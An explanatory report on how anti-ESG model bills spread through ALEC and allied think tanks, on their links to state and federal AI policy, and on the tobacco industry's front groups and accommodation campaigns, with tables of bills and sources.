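A narrower law would restrict banks less. Most could cite credit risk or falling demand for coal, and a state that had to take such reasons seriously would list few banks. It also could not list a firm merely for joining a climate alliance. Yet departures from those alliances are the clearest change in behavior linked to the Texas list, so the features that make SB 13 vulnerable in court probably account for much of its influence.

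## Model bills: how anti-ESG laws spread and how the same networks reached AI policy

States that copied SB 13 also copied its legal weaknesses. Nearly all anti-boycott laws excuse a firm that had an "ordinary business purpose", and some never define the phrase, according to Davis Polk's *Survey of state law restrictions on ESG*. The wording spread through model bills. Supporters distributed these bills through the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a membership organization for state legislators, even though its board rejected the two main anti-boycott drafts. ALEC also has a model bill that limits state regulation of computing, which is the clearest link between the anti-ESG campaign and AI policy.

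### How the Texas law became a model

The campaign's first attempt, a 2021 effort to get West Virginia to ban banks that used ESG measures in lending, failed, according to The Hill's *Documents reveal how fossil fuel industry created, pushed anti-ESG campaign*. InfluenceMap, a think tank that studies corporate lobbying on climate policy, obtained emails from that February and concluded that the fossil fuel industry had helped to write and distribute the early bills. The emails are better evidence of the industry's involvement than the laws, which legislators might have passed for partisan reasons.

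The version that spread came from the Texas Public Policy Foundation. Bud Brigham, a fracking executive, wrote a paper for the foundation in 2021 that called energy discrimination the "greatest threat to capitalism". According to *2023 Statehouse Report* (Gibson and Sawyer, 2023), people affiliated with the foundation later claimed a central role in writing SB 13. Gibson and Sawyer wrote the report for Pleiades Strategy, a consultancy that supports ESG investing, and they are obviously hostile to the campaign. Their judgments of motive deserve some skepticism, but they document bills and testimony in unusual detail.

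Jason Isaac of the Texas foundation took the bill to ALEC's meeting in December 2021. In an email quoted by Common Dreams (2021), he urged members to vote for it and wrote that it was "based on anti-BDS legislation supported by ALEC regarding Israel". BDS is the campaign for boycotts, divestment and sanctions against Israel.

Only legislators can submit draft models to ALEC. Its task forces debate and vote on them, and its board gives final approval. The energy task force passed this draft on December 3, but the board didn't approve it. Good Morning America reported that ALEC had approved the model at the meeting, while ALEC's *Setting the Record Straight* called such claims false. The task force's vote probably explains the confusion. ALEC also said it "did not write" the draft because a legislator had submitted it. That fairly answers the charge that its staff invented the bill, but it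 omits the Texas foundation's role.

The board's decision made little practical difference, as Kentucky, Oklahoma, Tennessee and West Virginia passed similar laws within about a year. The Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group, obtained a registration list for the ALEC meeting and found that several legislators who attended later sponsored such bills in their own states. Some of them might have copied the Texas law even if they hadn't attended, since it was public.

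### The Texas law and the ALEC draft compared

Texas passed its law, SB 13, two months before a legislator introduced the draft model bill at ALEC, so the model bill was copied from the law. *Energy Discrimination Elimination Act*, a page on ALEC Exposed, a website run by ALEC's critics, reproduces the draft in full. The draft's definition of a boycott covers the same conduct in the same order as SB 13, including the catch-all "any action" and the odd condition about environmental pledges.

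| Provision | Texas SB 13 | ALEC draft |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse for a boycott | "Ordinary business purpose", undefined | The same |
| Firm ignores a request to verify | Presumed to boycott after 60 days | The same |
| Time for a listed firm to stop | 90 days after notice | The same |
| Schedule for selling shares | Half in 180 days, all in 360 | Left blank |
| Contracts covered | $100,000 or more, with firms of at least 10 employees | Amount left blank, same number of employees |
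| Lawsuits by pension members | Barred | Barred |
| Exemption for fiduciary duty | Included | Optional |

A legislator in another state could fill in the blanks and introduce the bill. The optional fiduciary exemption in the last row matters most. Kentucky's county pension system relied on such an exemption when it declined to take part in that state's law, so pension funds would have much less room to refuse in a state that omitted the clause.

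The draft also opens with eight findings that could justify Texas-style bills. According to these findings, banks are denying credit to sound energy companies "solely" to reduce the emissions in their loan portfolios, and large investors are colluding against the industry. A legislature that adopted the findings would be endorsing the claim about credit, for which the bill's Texas sponsors had offered little evidence.

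### New versions for more industries

At the end of 2022, ALEC and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, began circulating a broader bill, the Eliminate Economic Boycotts Act. It added mining, agriculture and timber to the protected industries, and Heritage's version added firearms. Heritage also wanted to protect companies that refuse to facilitate access to abortion or gender transition. ALEC's board rejected this model bill too, reportedly because banking lobbyists opposed it, but legislators introduced it anyway.

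Gibson and Sawyer matched bills to their sources by looking for distinctive phrases. For example, the Foundation for Government Accountability, a Florida think tank, used "reasonable business purpose" where other drafters wrote "ordinary business purpose". A bill can resemble more than one model, so it may be counted in more than one row of the following table.

| Model bill | Main promoter | What it restricts | Bills in 2023 | Laws in 2023 |
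|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Discrimination Elimination Act | Texas Public Policy Foundation | State business with firms that boycott fossil fuels | 9 | 0 |
| Eliminate Economic Boycotts Act | Heritage Foundation | State business with firms that boycott any of several industries | 31 | 5 |
| Protecting Free Enterprise and Investments Act | Foundation for Government Accountability | State contracts, pension investments and shareholder votes | 16 | 3 |
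| State Government Employee Retirement Protection Act | ALEC | Pension managers' use of nonfinancial factors | 33 | 7 |
| State Pension Fiduciary Duty Act | Heritage Foundation | Pension managers' use of nonfinancial factors | 21 | 4 |
| Fair Access to Financial Services Act | Heartland Institute | Private firms' reasons for refusing a customer | 25 | 0 |

ALEC's model pension bill was the most successful. It requires pension managers to consider only "pecuniary", or financial, factors. The wording resembles their existing duty, but the bill's definitions exclude risks that are "systemic" or that involve great uncertainty about the distant future. Much of the financial risk from climate change fits one of these descriptions.

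The Heartland Institute, a think tank known for disputing climate science, had the least success. Its model "fair access" bill would forbid financial firms from refusing customers for political or reputational reasons. Legislators were evidently more willing to restrict how the state used its own money than to tell private banks whom to serve. State bills can also become models. Heartland's Bette Grande supplied the language for a North Dakota bill, which Heartland then circulated as a model.

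Supporters of anti-ESG laws kept trying to regulate private banks. The Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group, wrote the Equality in Financial Services Act, which exposes banks, insurers and payment companies to lawsuits and penalties over their reasons for refusing service. *2025 Statehouse Report* (Gibson, Sawyer and Siegel, 2025) counts 46 versions introduced in 21 states in 2024 and 2025. Only Florida, Tennessee and Idaho had passed one by mid-2025.

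### Treasurers, witnesses and donors

The State Financial Officers Foundation encouraged state treasurers and comptrollers, who would run the restricted lists, to support anti-ESG bills and to use their existing powers for the same purpose. Glenn Hegar of Texas and Todd Russ of Oklahoma were both members.

Some members did not fully support anti-ESG bills in their own states. Kansas Treasurer Steven Johnson had concerns about his state's pension bills. Wyoming Treasurer Curt Meier fought a 2025 bill, predicting that "the better half" of his staff would quit if it passed and that the state's investment managers would leave too. Lobbyists for oil, gas and mining companies also opposed the bill, although its sponsors claimed to be protecting those industries. Some members may have resisted because treasurers have to keep investing the state's money after the legislature adjourns.

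Staff from the think tanks often traveled to testify. Brent Bennett of the Texas Public Policy Foundation supported an unsuccessful North Dakota pension bill in 2023. Jan Murtha, the head of the state's investment office, told legislators that Bennett had greatly underestimated the bill's cost by relying on irrelevant data. Other officials explained that North Dakota, unlike Texas, needed outside capital to build carbon capture projects.

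Vivek Ramaswamy, who helped introduce a South Carolina bill, had a business interest in the issue. He had founded an asset management firm that campaigned against ESG, and Indiana's public retirement system hired a consulting firm he had co-founded to advise it on shareholder votes. Outside witnesses don't seem to have helped much. Gibson and Sawyer knew of only two 2023 pension laws, Indiana's and Montana's, that passed with support from out-of-state members of the State Policy Network, an alliance of conservative think tanks. Poor lobbying disclosure may have hidden others.

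The Texas Public Policy Foundation's funding is the best documented. Since 2012, it has received at least $8.8 million from groups linked to the Koch family, whose company has large fossil fuel operations, along with money from ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Chevron, according to Common Dreams. Organizations controlled by Leonard Leo, a conservative legal activist, have given substantial sums to many groups in the campaign, including the Foundation for Government Accountability. The donors to the State Financial Officers Foundation are largely unknown.

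These records show that companies and donors with an interest in fossil fuels helped fund the groups, but not that anyone paid for a particular bill. Some of the Koch money predates the anti-ESG campaign by years. Companies' own lobbying is more direct evidence of their support for specific legislation. ExxonMobil was the leading supporter of a 2025 Texas law that restricts the advice shareholders receive on how to vote, while it was fighting some of its own shareholders.

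### How many bills passed, and where

Pleiades counted 482 anti-ESG bills and resolutions in 42 states between 2021 and mid-2025, and 52 of them became law in 21 states. Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American politics, counts both pro- and anti-ESG laws and covers more subjects, including restrictions on diversity programs. The annual figures below come from Pleiades, partly as reported by S&P Global, and from Ballotpedia (2025) and its *Special session recap* (2026).

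| Year | Anti-ESG bills introduced (Pleiades) | Anti-ESG laws (Pleiades) | ESG laws for and against (Ballotpedia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | 13 |
| 2022 | – | – | 17 |
| 2023 | 165 | 23 | 45 |
| 2024 | 95, plus 55 carried over | 6 | 34 |
| 2025 | 106 | 9 signed by early July, 2 more awaiting signature | 27 |
| 2026 | – | – | 14 |

The two organizations' counts of laws differ, but both peak in 2023. By Ballotpedia's count, legislators introduced 174 bills for or against ESG in 2026 and enacted the fewest since 2021. Some bills were still pending, so the decline doesn't prove that supporters had lost interest.

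They had also moved on to new subjects. Anti-boycott laws peaked at 12 in 2023. Laws against ESG scoring and alleged discrimination by banks rose from seven that year to 14 in 2025. In 2026 the most common new law regulated proxy advisers, the subject of the model promoted by Consumers Defense. Tennessee, Oklahoma, Indiana, Kentucky and Kansas passed one. In Kentucky and Kansas, legislators overrode vetoes by Democratic governors.

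Party control is by far the clearest predictor of whether a state supports or opposes ESG. Ballotpedia counted 155 ESG laws passed from 2020 to 2026. States where Republicans held the governorship and both legislative chambers passed 94 of them, all opposing ESG. States under full Democratic control passed 38, of which 33 supported it. South Dakota was the only state under full Republican control that passed no ESG law.

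This explains much less about why Republican states differ from one another. Ballotpedia found that Arkansas had enacted 12 anti-ESG bills since 2021 and rejected five, while Missouri had enacted one of 55. Dependence on fossil fuels is consistent with the early laws, since Texas, Oklahoma, West Virginia and Kentucky all produce coal, oil or gas, but it doesn't explain the later ones well. Idaho produces very little fossil fuel and had passed eight laws, while Wyoming, the country's largest coal producer, rejected several of the harshest bills. A proper study would compare states under the same party to test which of fossil fuel revenue, ties to ALEC or organized opposition best explains the remaining differences.

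### Bills that bankers and pension funds stopped

Organized opposition probably helps explain why anti-ESG bills failed in some states and passed in others. Business lobbyists opposed the bills in at least 17 states in 2023, and public pension officials raised concerns in at least 13. In South Dakota, at least seven local business associations, including those for bankers, retailers and electric utilities, opposed an anti-boycott bill, and legislators voted it down 12 to 1. Similar bills passed in Arkansas, Idaho and Utah, where hearings drew little public opposition from business.

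Cost estimates gave opponents a more useful argument than the merits of ESG did. North Dakota officials calculated that the bill Bennett supported would require at least 25 new employees and $10.2 million a year. Pension officials estimated lost returns of $6.7 billion over a decade in Indiana and $3.6 billion in Kansas. Both legislatures then weakened their bills and passed them, though Kansas still expected to spend $915,000 a year administering the final law. Pension managers have an interest in keeping their discretion, so their largest estimates may assume the harshest reading of a bill. In Nebraska, the state investment council complained that legislators had given it too little time to estimate a bill's effects, and its investment officer urged them to pause. The bill was still in committee when the session ended.

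Local governments objected to extra work and higher prices. Arizona's county supervisors warned that one bill would delay purchasing because officials would have to check whether each supplier complied. Governor Katie Hobbs, a Democrat, vetoed it. Kansas City officials expected a Missouri bill to harm the city's finances. All 13 of Missouri's anti-ESG bills failed that year.

Many bills that survived were much weaker than the models. All but four of those passed in 2023 were significantly revised, according to S&P Global, usually to soften a mandate or add an exception. West Virginia's pension law lets the state's investment boards ignore its voting rules if compliance would significantly raise costs. In Alabama, the governor's office and the finance department supplied an amendment that exempted municipal bonds, which removed the part most likely to repeat Texas's experience. E&E News' *States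 shrug off warnings, plow ahead with anti-ESG laws* likewise found that legislatures had defeated or weakened most of the aggressive proposals.

Gibson and colleagues argue that even a weak bill can make companies more cautious about the climate. This is plausible because companies have to respond to the risk of a harsh law before they know what will pass. But that also makes the claim hard to test, since both a strong law and a failed bill could count as evidence of pressure.

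### The supporters' case, and copying by the other side

Supporters describe the campaign as a defense against discrimination. According to the findings in the ALEC draft, cutting the supply of fossil fuels without a ready substitute raises energy prices, especially for the poor, and denying capital to American and European producers helps hostile countries. ALEC has described the legislators who introduced the bill as protecting major industries in their states. These are ordinary reasons for a state to pass a law, and support from wealthy donors doesn't make them false. But the argument about prices depends on banks having cut credit enough to reduce production, which supporters haven't shown.

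ALEC also defends the use of model bills as an open process in which legislators debate and improve one another's ideas. A finished draft can help a part-time legislator with few staff, but a sponsor may not understand the text. In Arkansas, a Republican senator asked the sponsor of an anti-boycott bill what it would cost, and complained that he shouldn't have to vote without knowing.

Liberal legislators also share drafts, through groups such as the State Innovation Exchange. States under Democratic control also use public business to influence private companies, through 12 laws that put ESG requirements into state contracts or licensing. Heartland's fair access bill appears to take its title from bills with a different purpose, which Democrats introduced in Congress in 2020 and 2022 to combat racial discrimination in finance.

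### From energy to computing

ALEC has a model Right to Compute Act, and Montana enacted a law with that name in April 2025. Under the Montana law, the government may restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only when the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. American courts apply a similar test to laws that limit fundamental rights, and governments often fail it. If a Montana city tried to cap the size of data centers, a company could argue that the city had to prove no narrower rule would work. The law imposes one duty on AI users, who must have a risk management policy if AI controls critical infrastructure.

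The protection is weaker than it sounds, because a later legislature can repeal or amend an ordinary statute. It would restrain agencies and local governments more than it would the legislature.

ALEC's role in both campaigns does not by itself show that the same people were behind them. Its members work on many subjects, including a model bill on protests at pipelines, and different legislators and donors may care about each one. General donations to ALEC or to a think tank would not establish that the same people had paid for both bills. The bills also work differently. The Right to Compute Act limits what the government may do to owners of computers, while an anti-boycott law like the energy bill penalizes private firms that refuse to deal with an industry. A bank could refuse to finance any AI company without violating Montana's law.

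The campaign for federal preemption, in which federal law would displace state AI laws, has a weaker connection to the anti-ESG network. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. The bill exempted laws that remove obstacles to AI, so Montana's law would probably have survived. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill. Almost every Republican senator voted to remove it, including those from the states with the most anti-ESG laws.

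President Trump tried another approach in December 2025, issuing an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and directed agencies to consider withholding some federal funds from states with such laws. A president can't displace state laws by order alone, so the policy depends on judges, Congress or states yielding to financial pressure. State legislators were still proposing AI laws early the next year, and by mid-January 2026 they had filed or introduced more than 150 AI bills in 19 states, according to LexisNexis' *States Continue to Focus on AI Early in 2026* (2026).

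Regulated industries have long used preemption. Tobacco companies sought state laws that would block stricter local smoking rules, and super PACs funded by AI investors and executives now support a single federal standard for AI. But federal preemption conflicts with the approach of the anti-ESG campaign, which relied on states' freedom to make their own rules. In 2023, the campaign's allies in eight states introduced bills or resolutions to resist federal rules, including one on climate disclosure. ALEC names federalism as one of its guiding principles. Its members can support a right to compute without abandoning that principle, but they would have more trouble explaining why the federal government should stop states from regulating AI.

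## Smokers' rights groups and other concealed tobacco sponsorship

The think tanks behind the anti-ESG bills often kept their donors private, but they argued for the bills under their own names. Tobacco companies went further by paying public relations firms to create groups of apparently independent smokers and taxpayers, and they kept their own names off much of the literature. The most ambitious of these groups, the National Smokers Alliance, won more campaigns than it lost, though the industry might have won some of them anyway.

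### Why a distrusted industry wants others to speak for it

Politicians discount protests from an organization with an obvious stake in a decision, because they expect it to protest whether or not voters agree. In *The Creation of Industry Front Groups*, Apollonio and Bero (2007) use this point from economic models of lobbying to explain why a tobacco company would hide behind a citizens' group.

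An example with invented numbers shows how the discount works. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a smoking ban is unpopular with her constituents. A letter from Philip Morris opposing the ban shouldn't change her estimate, because the company would have sent it either way. Protests by local smokers are better evidence. If they happen 60 percent of the time when a ban is unpopular and 10 percent of the time when it is popular, a protest should raise her estimate to about 86 percent. If she then learns that Philip Morris paid for the protest, and would have done so however voters felt, her estimate should fall back to 50 percent.

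A front group can be useful even when legislators guess who is behind it. By the 1990s, ties to tobacco companies had become a political liability. A politician who would not meet a tobacco lobbyist could still meet a delegation of bar owners, as long as voters believed the delegation was independent.

### From health to government intrusion

These groups also needed an argument that didn't depend on smoking being safe. In 1978 the Tobacco Institute, the American industry's trade association, gave a presentation on its fight against a California ballot measure on clean indoor air. According to SourceWatch's *Tobacco industry public relations strategies*, the speaker said the industry could not win on health and had to "shift the battleground from health to a field more distant and less volatile". The speaker named "government intrusion into our lives" as the best alternative.

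The presentation is good evidence that the industry chose the argument because it was useful. That doesn't make the argument wrong, since a person can accept all the medical evidence and still think a bar owner should decide who may smoke there. But the argument draws attention to the smoker's freedom and away from the waiter who has to breathe the smoke.

The argument worked best when smokers made it themselves, but few volunteered. In SourceWatch's *Tobacco Institute Public Smoking Program State Activities Division*, a Tobacco Institute speaker admits that smokers had been "less than willing to stand up for themselves". So when the Massachusetts transportation authority restricted smoking, the industry organized a group called Commuters for Fair Treatment to complain to the press and the legislature.

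R.J. Reynolds tried to build a more lasting movement. It offered smokers a toll-free hotline, a newsletter with alerts about local bills, and a guide to fighting city ordinances. The Tobacco Institute supplied draft letters and preprinted postcards addressed to public officials. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Tobacco Industry's Smoke Screen* describes recruitment meetings at which nobody mentioned the health effects of smoking or the rights of nonsmokers. Smokers who called a Reynolds hotline could easily have known who was paying for it, but a city council member who received one of the postcards might not have known that the Tobacco Institute had supplied it.

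Reynolds's "Partisan Movement" recruited smokers, tobacco employees, retailers, growers and advertisers, according to SourceWatch's *Smokers Rights Groups*. The company hoped the movement would eventually sustain itself, according to a conference paper by Smith and Malone (2003). But most smokers' rights groups attracted few members and soon folded. The industry's own advertising may have been partly to blame, because it portrayed smokers as carefree, an image that didn't fit with attending meetings about indoor air rules.

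### The National Smokers Alliance

In 1993, Philip Morris's paid organizers at Burson-Marsteller, one of the world's largest public relations firms, began recruiting members for the National Smokers Alliance through the firm's grassroots lobbying unit. Thomas Humber, a Burson-Marsteller vice president, ran the Alliance, and its advisers included politicians from both parties. In *National Smokers Alliance*, a hostile but detailed account, Stauber (1994) reports that the group's materials did not name its corporate funders. Brown & Williamson and Lorillard also gave money, according to a news story that the Media Awareness Project reposted as *Bar Smoking Ban Still Controversial*.

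The Alliance advertised in newspapers and paid hundreds of young people, mostly unemployed college students, to sign up smokers in bars and bowling alleys. The head of its membership drive said that 180 recruiters in Chicago had enlisted more than 40,000 people in two months. By mid-1994 the Alliance claimed more than 300,000 members nationally.

The Alliance later claimed three million members, including 400,000 in California, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tobacco Group Campaigns to Head Off Bar Smoking Ban*. Three million would have been about 6 percent of American smokers. But signing up with a paid recruiter in a bar requires little commitment, and the Alliance's finances suggest that few members had much. New members recruited by existing ones paid $10 in 1994. At that rate, three million members would have raised $30 million. Instead, after Philip Morris withdrew its support,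 Humber wrote to Lorillard in July 1999 to ask for money, and the group's national operations ended that year.

Members received stickers to leave in shops and restaurants, with a space to write how much they had spent there. In one mailing, hundreds of thousands of smokers were asked to write to the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to oppose a proposed rule on indoor air. Burson-Marsteller also suggested using the Alliance against businesses that voluntarily went smoke-free. A list of its ideas in SourceWatch's *Additional Items for Discussion* includes an advertising campaign to draw customers away from Taco Bell, which had done so. The campaign would have punished a private company for excluding smoking, much as anti-boycott laws punish banks for excluding oil companies. The list doesn't show that anyone carried it out.

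The Alliance's best-documented campaign began when California extended its workplace smoking ban to bars in January 1998. The group distributed coasters printed with "I'm a constituent, not a criminal", which customers signed and bar owners mailed to elected officials. It also sponsored news conferences in five cities on one day in February, at which bar owners lit cigarettes on camera and described lost business, according to the Los Angeles Times (1998).

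The campaign had early success when the State Assembly voted to lift the ban within weeks of its taking effect (Olney, 1998, *Bars, Bans & Business*). But the ban was still in force that summer, and the public seemed to accept it. Hotel Online (1998) reported a survey in which 59 percent of bar patrons supported the law and 39 percent disapproved. The survey's sponsors wanted to keep the ban, but a newspaper poll the month before had also found that most Californians favored it. Only 26 percent of the patrons surveyed smoked, so bar owners who listened mainly to angry smokers could easily have misjudged their customers.

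### What exposure did

Journalists identified the Alliance's backers early. In May 1994 Peter Stone wrote in the *National Journal* that the group was "increasingly looking like a subsidiary of Burson-Marsteller". The Alliance continued for another five years, so it remained useful after this exposure. Smokers who signed coasters in bars had probably never read the *National Journal*, and a legislator could treat the signatures as a sign of how constituents would vote even if he knew who had printed the coasters.

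Exposure of the Alliance's industry ties helped its opponents respond quickly. When the Alliance ran advertisements in 1998 against Senator John McCain's tobacco control bill, its opponents ran an advertisement calling the group a tobacco industry front, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Ad Challenges False Tobacco Ad Campaign* (1998). The bill failed in the Senate the following month. The Alliance's advertisements were only part of a larger industry campaign, so the bill's failure is little evidence of their effect.

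In Britain, FOREST (the Freedom Organisation for the Right to Enjoy Smoking Tobacco) has lasted much longer. It dates from 1979, and by its own account a pipe-smoking war veteran led the effort to start it. Powerbase's *Freedom Organisation for the Right to Enjoy Smoking Tobacco* contrasts this story with minutes from the same year, in which members of the British tobacco companies' trade group discussed plans to set FOREST up. The group survived the disclosure of its industry ties. *Tobacco industry lobbyists adopt new aggressive tactics* (Torjesen, 2014) reported that FOREST launched a campaign in 2014 to recruit the alcohol and fast food industries, arguing that health campaigners would target their customers next.

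FOREST's survival is consistent with the lobbying theory, because the group doesn't depend on people mistaking it for a spontaneous movement. It can give journalists a smoker's point of view and legislators an argument about freedom even when both know who funds it. It is much less useful as evidence of public opinion.

Newer groups campaign on consumer choice. The Consumer Choice Center, which campaigns on vaping and other issues, has received money from three of the four largest multinational tobacco companies and from the US company Altria, according to TobaccoTactics' *Consumer Choice Center*. It joined Germany's lobbying register in April 2026, but its entry gives only its total funding. The register does not require donors' names, so the sponsorship remains nearly as hard to see as before. BMJ's *Behind Closed Doors* (2026) counts 15 lobbying groups involved in the industry's efforts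 to influence the European Union, eight of them less than three years old.

### Get Government Off Our Back

People may suspect that a tobacco company is paying for a smokers' group. Reynolds avoided that suspicion in 1994 by creating a coalition that wasn't openly about smoking. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had announced in February that it intended to regulate tobacco as a drug, and OSHA had proposed its indoor air rule in April. In June Reynolds ran a newspaper advertisement in which a smoker beside a pickup truck said he would "like to get the government off my back". He warned that after cigarettes the government would come for "liquor and fast food and buttermilk".

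In October 1994 the public relations firm Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin proposed a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back. Apollonio and Bero reconstructed its history from about 200 documents. Its first press release named 11 North Carolina organizations, several of them associations of tobacco growers and distributors. By early 1995 the organizers had replaced them with 39 mostly national groups that had no obvious connection to tobacco. At least 18 of these groups had received tobacco money, including ALEC and the Heartland Institute, which both later promoted anti-ESG bills.

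*The Policy Dystopia Model*, a review of tobacco companies' political activity, calls this kind of alliance a "grafted" common interest. Unlike a cigarette wholesaler, a property rights group doesn't already share the industry's commercial interests, so the company has to take up the group's cause and attach its own to it. The review identified more than 50 such coalitions.

The coalition held rallies in 12 states in March 1995 and asked politicians to sign a resolution against new regulation. Reynolds recruited a Florida state senator, Mario Diaz-Balart, to speak at one rally with "no mention of tobacco". People from member organizations also signed opinion articles that Reynolds had written. In its literature, the coalition attributed its growth to popular anger at government waste. Its organizers said it protected small firms from large ones that welcomed regulation.

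Apollonio and Bero found no press report from the time that connected the coalition with Reynolds, although its first press release listed tobacco growers among its members. Its short life helped conceal the connection, because it no longer appeared in Reynolds's documents as an active project by the start of 1996, before anyone had looked closely. The first published account the two researchers found that described it as a front group was an academic paper from 2002.

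### Ordinances delayed and campaigns lost

A petition delayed a restaurant smoking ban in Long Beach, California. In April 1991 the city council voted to ban smoking in restaurants by 1994. Paid workers then collected enough signatures to force the council either to repeal the ordinance or to put it to voters, and the council suspended it while considering a weaker one. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the workers represented Californians for Fair Business Policy, whose official filings listed tobacco manufacturers, wholesalers and restaurants as sponsors. Because the signatures had legal force, the council had to respond whether or not it knew who was behind the petition, so the group's bland name mattered mainly to the people who signed.

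Philip Morris tried something similar statewide in 1994. According to Stauber, it reportedly gave half a million dollars to a consulting firm whose front group, Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions, gathered signatures for a ballot measure. The measure would have overridden hundreds of stricter local ordinances, though some signers must have thought they were supporting tougher rules. Voters rejected it that November.

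Givel, a political scientist at the University of Oklahoma, found that the National Smokers Alliance won four of its five national campaigns, one of its four state campaigns, and 19 of its 31 local campaigns. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, had claimed that health advocates couldn't beat him in state legislatures and that he couldn't beat them in city councils. The Alliance instead lost most of its state campaigns and won most of its local ones, though four state campaigns are too few to refute him.

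The Alliance's side won 24 of 40 campaigns, but the Alliance may not have decided all of those outcomes. Tobacco lobbyists and restaurant and hotel associations often opposed the same bans, and some proposals would have failed even without organized opposition. The Alliance may also have chosen places where it expected to win. Judging its influence would require knowing how similar towns voted without its involvement.

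Apollonio and Bero call Get Government Off Our Back "an unqualified success" and credit it with helping to derail both federal rules. The chronology doesn't support so strong a claim. The FDA announced its draft rule in August 1995, after the rallies, and issued a final version a year later. The Supreme Court struck that rule down in 2000 because Congress had not given the agency authority over tobacco, a reason unrelated to the rule's popularity. OSHA withdrew its proposal in December 2001, almost six years after Reynolds had lost interest in the coalition. Industry pressure probably contributed to the delay at OSHA, since tobacco companies had solicited most of the more than 115,000 comments the agency received, but the coalition was only one of several ways the companies applied that pressure.

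In February 1995, the House of Representatives also passed a freeze on new federal regulations, in language nearly identical to the coalition's resolution. Apollonio and Bero found no evidence that anyone had deliberately copied the resolution, and Republicans had been campaigning against regulation before the coalition existed.

Industry documents are much better evidence of who paid for a group, and why, than of what the group achieved. A public relations firm has an incentive to tell a client that its work is going well, especially in a memo that proposes more of it, as Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin's did in April 1995. Apollonio and Bero acknowledge that the documents can't show how much influence the coalition had, but they take Reynolds's spending as a sign that the coalition was useful. The spending shows only that Reynolds expected it to be useful. Their work also had an interested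 sponsor, the American Legacy Foundation, an anti-smoking charity that later helped to pay for SourceWatch's tobacco pages.

### Smokers and bar owners who meant it

Many people in these campaigns sincerely opposed the bans. The Los Angeles Times article *Behind Fuming Bar Owners Is Savvy, Well-Heeled Group* attributed much of the California revolt to the Alliance but described the owners' complaints as real. One Hollywood bartender said at a news conference that he would soon be "living out of my car". He may have been wrong about the ban's long-term effect on his income, but his worry was real. The campaigns misled the public about who had organized and paid for the protest, and how many people would have joined it otherwise.

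Health campaigners sometimes ignored this distinction. A 1999 Philip Morris memo indicated that FORCES, another smokers' rights group, did not accept tobacco industry money. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights knew of the memo and still listed the group among industry fronts and allies. Sharing the industry's opinion of smoking bans isn't enough to show that a group is a front. Taking industry money, as some AI advocacy groups do, doesn't prove that a group's members are insincere or that the donor wrote its positions. Stronger evidence would be that the company founded the group, chose its leaders or drafted its statements. Burson-Marsteller's control of the National Smokers Alliance met that standard.

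## The tobacco industry's accommodation campaign

Smokers' rights groups opposed restrictions outright. From 1989, Philip Morris also promoted accommodation, which encouraged restaurants, bars and hotels to rely on separate smoking areas, ventilation and mutual courtesy instead of a ban. Together with state laws that stopped cities from passing stricter limits, the campaign probably delayed smoke-free rules by a decade or more in some states. The delay was shorter elsewhere because ventilation didn't protect staff and most restaurants didn't lose business when smoking ended.

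### What the industry conceded

In 1978, tobacco companies defeated a California measure that would have created smoking and non-smoking sections. A decade later, they considered offering a similar arrangement. The Tobacco Institute drew up a plan, Operation Downunder, for its member companies to accept weak restrictions instead of fighting all of them. It then dropped the plan because it feared that any concession would draw attention to smoking in public and make other restrictions harder to oppose. Philip Morris disagreed and pursued accommodation on its own.

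Philip Morris tested the idea in Pittsburgh in June 1989, just after the city restricted smoking in public places. It bought space on 50 billboards, recruited about 100 restaurants and gave each a sign that read "Smokers and Non-Smokers Welcome". The campaign cost $2 million to $4 million, or at least $20,000 per restaurant. Guy Smith, a company vice president, was delighted that health campaigners didn't know how to respond to it "because it is so difficult to criticize".

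Some versions of the offer conceded almost nothing. *The so-called "Spanish model"*, a study of the industry's strategy in Europe and Latin America, describes an international program with three tiers. One created smoking and non-smoking rooms separated by ventilation, and another put smoking lounges in airports and other large public spaces. The third, for small cafes and bars, required no separate areas.

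Accommodation protected cigarette sales. People who can't smoke at work or in restaurants smoke less, and some of them quit. Philip Morris estimated in 1992 that smoke-free workplaces would cut consumption by 11 to 15 percent. The next year one of its analysts calculated that a drop of three to five cigarettes a day would cost manufacturers more than $1 billion a year in profit. A non-smoking section threatens sales much less, because smokers can still smoke at another table.

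The offer addressed customers but not employees. A diner who dislikes smoke can move or leave, but a waiter has to serve the smoking section. UCSF (2002) claimed that hospitality workers breathed more dangerous concentrations of secondhand smoke than any other group. If Philip Morris had acknowledged this risk, it would have had to show that ventilation made the air safe. Instead, the company stated on its website promoting ventilation that it "does not purport to address health effects".

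Ventilation can make smoke less noticeable without making it harmless. Separate smoking rooms don't solve the problem either. *Hotel smoking policies and their implementation*, a survey of California hotel managers, cites earlier measurements by the same researchers showing more nicotine in the non-smoking rooms of hotels with smoking rooms than in the rooms of hotels without them.

The tobacco industry had already made allies of several labor unions, even though unions had an obvious reason to speak up for workers. *Buying Innocence by Association* (Levin 1988) reported that the Tobacco Institute was giving about $100,000 to a joint venture of sheet metal workers and contractors. The venture trained people to detect indoor pollutants, except tobacco smoke, and to recommend ventilation, which sheet metal workers would then install. The institute also paid for a booklet, carrying the seals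 of five unions, that urged workers to be suspicious when a boss restricted smoking.

### Payments to restaurant and hotel associations

Philip Morris wanted restaurants and hotels to argue for accommodation. An internal document called the hospitality industry "our greatest potential ally" but "not necessarily a natural partner", since most of these businesses didn't sell the company's products. The company recruited them mainly by warning that smoking bans would drive customers away.

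Much of what is known about this effort comes from a 2002 study of the companies' internal documents by Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at UCSF, and two colleagues. They found that the industry funded and worked with more than 65 American hospitality groups. Where no existing association would cooperate, the industry created one.

Beverly Hills, California, banned smoking in restaurants in 1987. A public relations firm working for the tobacco industry set up the Beverly Hills Restaurant Association, which claimed that the ban had cut business by 30 percent. Within months the city council amended the ordinance to allow smoking sections. Sales tax records later showed that the ban had no effect on revenue.

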